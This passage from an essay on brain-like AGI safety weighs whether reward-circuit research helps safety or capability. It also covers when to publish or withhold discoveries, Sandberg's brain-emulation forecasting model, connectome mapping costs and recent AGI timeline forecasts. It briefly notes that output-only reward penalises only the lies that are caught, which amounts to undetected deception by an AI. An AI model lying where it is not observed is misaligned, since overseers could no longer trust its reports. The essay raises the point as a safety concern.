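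A catalogue of the intermediate rewards that guide a child towards language or tool use might be very valuable to an AI company, because such rewards can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to learn a task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a beginner has a one-in-four chance of getting each step right by luck. With a reward only at the end, the beginner would need about a million attempts (4¹⁰) to earn it once. With a reward for each correct step, a beginner who remembers every success would need only about 40 tries. Byrnes's view, according to the essay, that progress on reward functions is usually not even slightly helpful for creating AGI therefore seems too strong.

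His answer, as Marblestone explained it to Patel, is that a system needs far fewer drives to be smart than to have human social instincts and ethics. Patel objected that even an AGI obsessed with making paperclips would need curiosity to learn physics. Marblestone agreed and added an interest in other people, but thought the whole list was "pretty minimal". Humans may need eye contact to learn from others, but language models learned language without it. He suspects that a system that starts as a trained language model would need even fewer drives.

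Rewards also may not explain most of the brain's efficiency. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes contrasts people, who learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. One reader replied that evolution had already equipped people to see and move, that learners bring years of everyday experience, and that engineers have spent a century fitting roads to human abilities. If so, better rewards would close only part of the gap.

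Some discoveries about the reward system would therefore count as safety research and others as capability research. The table applies the arguments of Byrnes and Marblestone to five possible discoveries, including the workings of the brain's Thought Assessors, the links Byrnes proposes between inborn reactions and learned ideas.

| What researchers might discover | Would brain-like AGI need it? | Could it make AI learn faster? |
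|---|---|---|
| How the cortex changes with experience | Yes | Yes |
| How Thought Assessors work | Probably | Probably |
| What makes people curious | Some version of it | Yes, but AI researchers already have methods |
| Which training signals switch on at which age | Perhaps not | Quite possibly |
| What makes people care about others' welfare | No, if Byrnes is right | Probably very little |

Byrnes has another reason to expect social drives to stay neglected. Most AI reward functions score only what a system visibly does, so in practice a penalty for lying punishes only the lies that are caught. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that human social drives also respond to what is happening inside the brain. A person can feel proud just by imagining a friend's approval. Curiosity is one of the few rewards in AI research that similarly depend on what happens inside the system.

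But a method for rewarding thoughts could have other uses. A company might want its AI to get a reward when it realises that a plan will work, instead of months later when the plan succeeds. The mechanism that connects the drive to be kind to thoughts might therefore be useful for capability even if the drive itself isn't.

### Would someone have to discover it anyway?

In the comments under *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes proposes a test for findings that help both safety and capability. He imagines that he knows a secret, X, that is essential for building AGI and would also help another researcher find a way to align it. He would keep X to himself, because somebody will publish it before AGI arrives anyway, and the other researcher can start then. If a company instead discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety staff can use it, and the company will have less competition and more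 time.

To see why this might work, suppose that AGI always arrives four years after X is published. Alignment researchers then have four years to use X whether it comes out in 2030 or 2035, but publishing it in 2030 leaves them five fewer years for their other work.

The result is different if something else is delaying AGI. If the other ingredients won't be ready until 2042, AGI arrives then whether X is published in 2030 or 2035, but publishing in 2030 gives safety researchers twelve years to use it instead of seven. The extra years could matter a lot, because Byrnes himself argues that conceptual research takes years however many people work on it. His test works for a discovery that is the last missing ingredient of AGI but can be wrong about one that isn't.

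The test also gives little guidance on discoveries that AGI doesn't require but that would make it cheaper to build, such as the timing of the brain's training signals. No one would have to make such a discovery before AGI, so pursuing it would seem to pass the test, even though AI companies might benefit more than safety researchers.

Following the test can make safety research harder even when the test gives the right answer. Byrnes withholds some of his ideas about how AGI will work from other safety researchers, and suggests that they prepare for each possible answer. Three open questions with three possible answers each would give them 27 combinations to consider. A reader objected that engineers can't solve a problem they aren't free to discuss.

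### An appeal to Dileep George

Byrnes wrote an open response to Dileep George, a leading researcher who had co-founded Numenta and Vicarious, two companies that tried to build AI from ideas about the brain, and had then moved to DeepMind. Both men expected the common algorithm of the cortex to be the key to AGI, and George wanted to discover it. Byrnes asked him to work out first how to give such an AGI good motivations, and said he would then be happy for George to return to the cortex.

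George hoped that AI would develop gradually and that people would deal with problems as they appeared. Byrnes pointed out that people have long known about the danger of pandemics and still haven't prevented it. He also thought companies could make a lot of money from an AGI that cared nothing for people, just as slaveholders profited from people who hated them. He thought learning more about the cortex wouldn't solve this, because social drives come mainly from elsewhere in the brain.

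To meet the request, George would have to give up years of work on the problem he knows best. Doing so would also gain less time if others kept going, and Flourish is now looking for much the same algorithm. George has since joined Astera to lead its AGI programme, and Marblestone told Patel that Astera employs Byrnes too. Astera could therefore put research on motivations first in its own programmes, but its commitment to open science would make it hard to hold back an algorithm that its researchers found early.

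### What separation would cost science

Funders could ask for maps of only the parts of the brain that matter most for safety. Marblestone wants to map a whole mouse brain but only the steering subsystem of a human brain. He says a human brain is about 1,000 times bigger than a mouse's, so at $30 million per mouse brain, a complete human map would cost about $30 billion. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem is less than a tenth of the brain, so mapping it alone would cost less than $3 billion if cost is proportional to size.

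A map of the steering subsystem alone would cut off the connections that run beyond it. These could include the ones that link inborn drives to learned ideas, because Byrnes expects to find the Thought Assessors mainly in the striatum, which belongs to the learning subsystem. Including the striatum would help, but researchers would be mapping part of the learning machinery again. Doctors and neuroscientists who study memory or language would also get much less from a partial map than from a complete one.

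A reader of the essay against emulation recalled that the most promising near-term methods for detailed brain imaging reach only the outer few millimetres or centimetres. Another reader replied that ultrasound might reach deeper. Until it does, better imaging of living human brains will mostly reveal the cortex, even if funders pay for it for safety reasons.

A mapping team could also scan the whole brain, release the data on the reward circuits at once and withhold the cortical data for some years. The team would still have intact wires for its own analysis. But outsiders couldn't check the cortical tracing or use it in research on disease, and young scientists might have to wait years for credit. A five-year delay would gain at most five years, and less if another laboratory published a similar map. If Byrnes is right that the cortical data add little, the delay would hold back science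 for almost no benefit. Delay makes more sense for long-range wiring, which existing public samples can't show.

Withholding a result altogether would make the most sense for a learning rule that worked well in a computer, because a company could use it immediately. But the discoverers would lose the credit, other scientists couldn't find their mistakes, and someone else might publish the rule anyway. Byrnes describes keeping secrets as a mess with many bad consequences. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that when safety research has to engage with how AGI works, shared results tend to reach the people building AGI, but a small group that keeps its results to itself will probably find alignment too hard to solve alone.

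## Which bottleneck will fall first, and can anyone predict it?

Whether to publish a discovery, hold it back or fund more research like it depends on which other advances are coming soon. Anders Sandberg, for example, has simulated which ingredient of whole brain emulation will arrive last.

### A hundred thousand possible futures

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) assumes that emulating a human brain requires enough computing power to run the emulation in sufficient detail, a project with enough money to buy that power, technology that can scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Nobody knew when any of these would be ready, so Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures.

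For each future, the program picks a level of detail at random, centred on a fairly detailed model of the electrical activity in neurons. That gives the computing power *C* an emulation would need. The program then picks a budget *B* between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve *M*(*t*) for the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*, which it fits to a random sample of past data. The computers are ready in the first year when

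*M*(*t*) × *B* ≥ *C*

In Sandberg's model, serious work on scanning starts at a random date within 30 years and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Work on the neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years because he found it the hardest part to estimate. Emulation arrives when the computers, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready.

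A project that needs several things tends to finish later than the forecast for any one of them suggests. If computers, scanning and neuroscience each had an even chance of being ready by 2060, and the three chances were independent, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be one in eight.

Sandberg ran the model with two different records of how computers had improved in the past.

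| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Middle date for emulation, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Chance of emulation before 2040, if it arrives | 2.4% | 10% |

Both columns use the same assumptions about brains. A different set of figures for old computers made neuroscience the most likely bottleneck instead of computing power. Sandberg tells readers to be very skeptical of the predictions, since most of the inputs are his own guesses.

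The last ingredient also affects how much warning people get. If it is computing power, researchers will already have emulated small animals, and everyone can watch computers slowly approach human scale. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress. By then, computers might be cheap enough to run many emulations at once. Sandberg measured this surplus as the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day the first one worked. The surplus was never more than one when computing power came last. In the other futures it was usually below 1,000, but it reached the billions in the extreme ones.

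Computing power has probably stopped being the bottleneck. Running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour by the 2026 emulation essay's estimate, or roughly $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's range of budgets. Researchers at Fudan University in China have already simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 chips. According to Asimov Press, the simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, with only about 600 connections per neuron and wiring guessed from an MRI scan, so it was more a test of computers than an emulation.

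If computers are no longer the obstacle, neuroscience probably is. Excluding the futures in which computers came last, neuroscience came last in about four out of five with one set of data and three out of four with the other. The futures in which neuroscience comes last have the least warning. But if an emulation has to represent individual molecules, computing power could become the obstacle again.

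One of Sandberg's simplifications now looks mistaken. He left out computer memory because he expected there to be enough of it many years before processors were fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues now report that the main limits for mammal-sized brains are memory and the connections between chips.

### Would it be safer to get emulation early?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger from emulation probably depends on the order of the research. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggest more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start. Presumably this would help because the first emulations would not all be copies of one or two people, which is a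 risk in Sandberg's simulation when scanning comes last.

Today's supply of computers fits the argument about slow computers fairly well. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, so 1% of them could run 20. Twenty emulated people thinking at up to five times normal speed would not transform an economy. But if the supply grew 2.5-fold a year, the world's chips could run more than a million emulations by 2033, and a breakthrough that year could have much more sudden effects.

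Costs suggest a slightly later date. Sandberg thinks emulations become competitive with human workers at roughly $1 million. The cost of a year of emulation would have to fall 350-fold to reach that price, which would take about 17 years if the cost of computing halved every two years. An emulation that first worked in 2030 would therefore be too expensive to compete with human workers for a while, but one that first worked in 2048 might be cheap from the start.

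However, companies have bought these chips to run other kinds of AI. An early emulation would not make the arrival of other AGI more gradual, and Eckersley and Sandberg's argument covers only the dangers of emulation.

A scan-first approach looks much less practical. Schons extrapolates from mouse brains to a cost of about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each one after that, so a hundred scans would cost trillions. The raw images of one human brain would also fill about 1.2 zettabytes, while the world's total digital storage is tens to hundreds of zettabytes.

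A team could save space by keeping only the traced wiring, which would fit in a few petabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original size. But it would need to know which details it could safely discard. It would also have to choose which molecules to label before scanning, and since scanning destroys the brain, it couldn't label any it missed afterward. So the scan depends on some of the neuroscience that was supposed to come after it.

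### How much of any brain researchers have mapped

The largest complete connectomes are of two adult fruit flies. Researchers published the female's, with about 140,000 neurons, in October 2024. The male's followed in late 2025 and includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* also collects the best recordings of living neurons. The table's figure for the human map comes from Jain and Lichtman's *From Pixels to Minds* (2026).

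| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete | about 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Traced by software, with checking under way | 70–80% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | about 1% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | About 1 of 500 cubic millimetres | 1–2% |
| Human | about 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | close to 0% |

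Recording is the slower of the two. In the 1980s researchers could measure about five neurons 200 times a second. They can now measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, which is 20,000 times as much data. Measuring every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would require another 700-fold increase, which would take about 26 years at the average pace since the 1980s. Schons thinks recording a whole human brain this way may take centuries, if it is possible at all.

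Estimates for a complete mouse map vary widely. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, that having people check the tracing would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. In his guide, dated October 2025, Schons estimated $200 million to $300 million for the first map and $50 million to $75 million for each later one. In 2026 he wrote that new methods could produce a mouse map in about five years for $100 million.

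The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews with MIT brain researchers, gives a longer estimate of 10 to 15 more years. Funding explains part of the difference. Schons's five-year estimate assumes a large, centralised project, whereas the programme the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

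A human map would need much bigger savings. Checking a single mouse neuron still costs about $1,000. Schons calculates that a human map would cost $1 billion only if the price of the whole process fell to one cent per neuron.

### How neurons change over hours and days

Researchers are much further from knowing how neurons change. For decades they have had good equations for what a neuron does within milliseconds. Over minutes and hours, though, its connections grow stronger or weaker, and over days new ones form and old ones disappear. These changes depend on long chains of chemical reactions that respond to sleep, stress and hormones.

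To work out the rules, researchers want to watch the same connections in a living brain for several days. But the microscopes that show connections in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so they can capture each brain at only one moment. Neurons in a dish are easier to follow, but they may not behave as they would in an animal.

Schons budgets about $100 million for emulating an insect brain, including $75 million for recordings and maps from 50 animals. For extra experiments on how connections grow and disappear, he enters a question mark and the words "highly uncertain - no guess". The total therefore leaves out some of the work needed for an emulation that can learn.

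Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, assuming generous funding and no major problems. His more conservative estimate adds 20 to 50 years, which puts it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals. They would not have any one person's memories or character, so they would be of little use for copying a particular trusted person.

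### What AGI could and could not speed up

All these dates could change if AGI arrives first and takes over the research. The 2026 essay on emulation estimates that people would still need at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year, to emulate a human brain. They would have to learn how neurons change, test the whole method on a mouse, and then scan a person. Each step depends on the one before, so extra workers couldn't do them all at once.

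Six months would be possible only if computer simulations replaced most of the experiments, everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment. According to the essay, scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscopes to finish in one year, or 64,000 to finish in three months. Manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant types each year.

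Speeding up analysis alone can shorten a project only so much. Suppose mapping a brain takes six years of analysis and four years of chemistry and imaging. If AI did the analysis 100 times faster, the project would still take a little over four years. Making the analysis 1,000 times faster would save only a few more weeks. For the same reason, Schons is sceptical that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of steps that must happen in sequence.

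A very capable AI might find a better way to do the physical work, and by the essay's own account, the search for one was not thorough. But the essay argues that any method must extract petabytes of information from structures about 15 nanometres across, spread through more than a litre of tissue. This is a good reason to doubt that emulation would follow AGI within weeks, but it doesn't justify trusting an estimate of twelve months over one of eight or thirty.

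### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027. Its forecasts moved several times in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them.

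Three months later they sharply shortened their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Such an AI isn't necessarily AGI, but the group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

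The forecasters changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

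80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, so AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues put this five months ahead of their 2027 scenario. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that if each speed-up helps produce the next, what she calls a naive extrapolation of the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

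The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. Working out what a circuit in the hypothalamus is for is open-ended, and it needs laboratories, animals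 and trained staff. On their view, an AI that could do AI research might still take many years to transform neuroscience.

If the AI Futures Project is right, AGI could arrive before anyone has a complete wiring map of any mammal's brain. Even a five-year project to map a mouse brain would finish in about 2031 if it started now. If AGI took until 2045, researchers would probably have several mouse maps and might have spent a decade studying the reward circuits in them. In either case, a human emulation would be unlikely to come before AGI.

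### Why the dates keep moving

Forecast dates for brain maps have moved later. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that it wasn't crazy to hope for complete maps of primate brains in the 2020s and of human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the first whole map of an adult fly's brain replied that even a mouse map within roughly a decade was somewhat optimistic. In 2026 Byrnes spoke of a bare-bones human map in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money was short or technical problems arose.

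The date Byrnes hoped for moved back by about a decade in three years, though this was not a failed prediction, because he had stressed that "not crazy" was a weak claim. People with hopes of this kind tend to assume that every step will go well, which rarely happens in a project with many steps. But forecasters can't correct for this by adding ten years to everything, because some AGI forecasts moved much closer in the same three months that brain mapping stayed where it was.

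Sometimes AI removes an obstacle quickly enough to make a recent forecast obsolete. The Wellcome Trust report assumed that people would check about 800 cubic micrometres of mouse brain per hour of work. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that raised the rate to about 67,200, 84 times the earlier figure. If that held for a whole brain, the cost of checking a mouse map would fall from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million. The computer tracing that comes before this checking has also become much faster. In 2022, processing a mouse brain on 1,000 chips would have taken 226 years, and Schons now estimates one or two.

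Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the cost of human labour, and it doesn't mean that the remaining steps will improve as quickly. Once checking is about 500 times faster than in the 2023 estimate, imaging will take as long as checking, so further improvements in tracing will save hardly any time.

Researchers discover other obstacles only when they reach them. The first wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* took about a decade and came out in 1986. Jain and Lichtman note that by 2021 researchers could map eight worms in two years, about 40 times as fast. But no one has yet combined the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour into an account of how its 300 neurons work together. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the worm at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that its wiring alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate its brain. He wants to add the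 chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

Schons partly defends the worm researchers. A crawling worm swings its head and twists its body so fast that no algorithm can keep track of its neurons, and the best recordings of a freely moving worm cover less than a third of them. Some difficulties with the worm may therefore not apply to larger animals, which have difficulties of their own. Zanichelli and colleagues still don't know whether a good emulation needs supporting cells, particular proteins or the tiny channels that join some neurons directly. If it needs several of these, today's maps are missing important data.

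Sandberg explained in 2014 why neuroscience is so hard to forecast. People estimate how long a project will take by comparing it with similar past projects, but researchers can't tell which projects resemble theirs until they understand the problem quite well, and by then the comparison is too late to help.

### No finish line for safety

Even with a perfect forecast of discoveries, no one would know when researchers will understand enough to make AGI safe. Capability alone is hard to measure. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, though Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing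 that it had met the threshold, basing that judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

METR and Anthropic had a similar disagreement about earlier models, even though they had access to much of the same data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks in July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

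Safety knowledge has no agreed threshold, or even a disputed one, for when we know enough. Suppose the proposed experiments on bonding in prairie voles went well, and a small AI system trained on a similar reward behaved kindly. That would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that a far more capable system would stay kind. So one researcher might say the problem was solved in 2035, and another might say it was still open in 2050.

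Emulation researchers have a milder version of this problem because they can compare an emulation with the real animal, while nobody has a safe AGI to compare a new one with. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard way to judge an emulation. They recommend testing how it behaves in a body and how it responds when researchers disturb its neurons.

### Predicting the order without the dates

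People can sometimes predict which of two things will come first without knowing when either will happen. Suppose forecasters expect A to arrive *d* years before B. Their errors follow bell curves with standard deviations *σ*_A and *σ*_B, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. The chance that B comes first is then

Φ(−*d* / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² − 2*ρσ*_A*σ*_B))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With invented standard deviations of ten years for both, the results are as follows.

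| Expected gap | Chance the order reverses, errors unrelated | Chance the order reverses, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8% | 2% |
| 5 years | 36% | 31% |
| 2 years | 44% | 42% |

A positive correlation is realistic when AI speeds up both A and B, because unexpectedly fast or slow AI progress then moves both dates in the same direction. AGI and human emulation seem to fit the first row. Most current estimates put them about two decades apart, and faster AI would bring both forward, so we can predict fairly safely that AGI will come first, even though nobody knows the year.

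The race between understanding the cortex's learning algorithm and understanding the reward circuits looks more like the last row. Byrnes expects the cortex to come first unless people deliberately support work on the reward circuits, but he gives no dates, and a cheap map of the mouse brain could help either effort. Someone could run Sandberg's simulation on this race too, but almost every input would be the kind of neuroscience estimate that he considered impossible to make well.

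Extra research could have more effect on which of two advances comes first when they are expected close together than when they are expected far apart. Suppose the reward circuits are expected to be understood two years after the cortex algorithm, and a large project brings them forward by seven years without affecting the cortex work. If the errors in the two forecasts are unrelated, the chance that the reward circuits come first rises from 44% to 64%. If a project instead brought forward by seven years a brain emulation expected 20 years after AGI, the emulation's chance of coming first would rise only from 8% to 18%.
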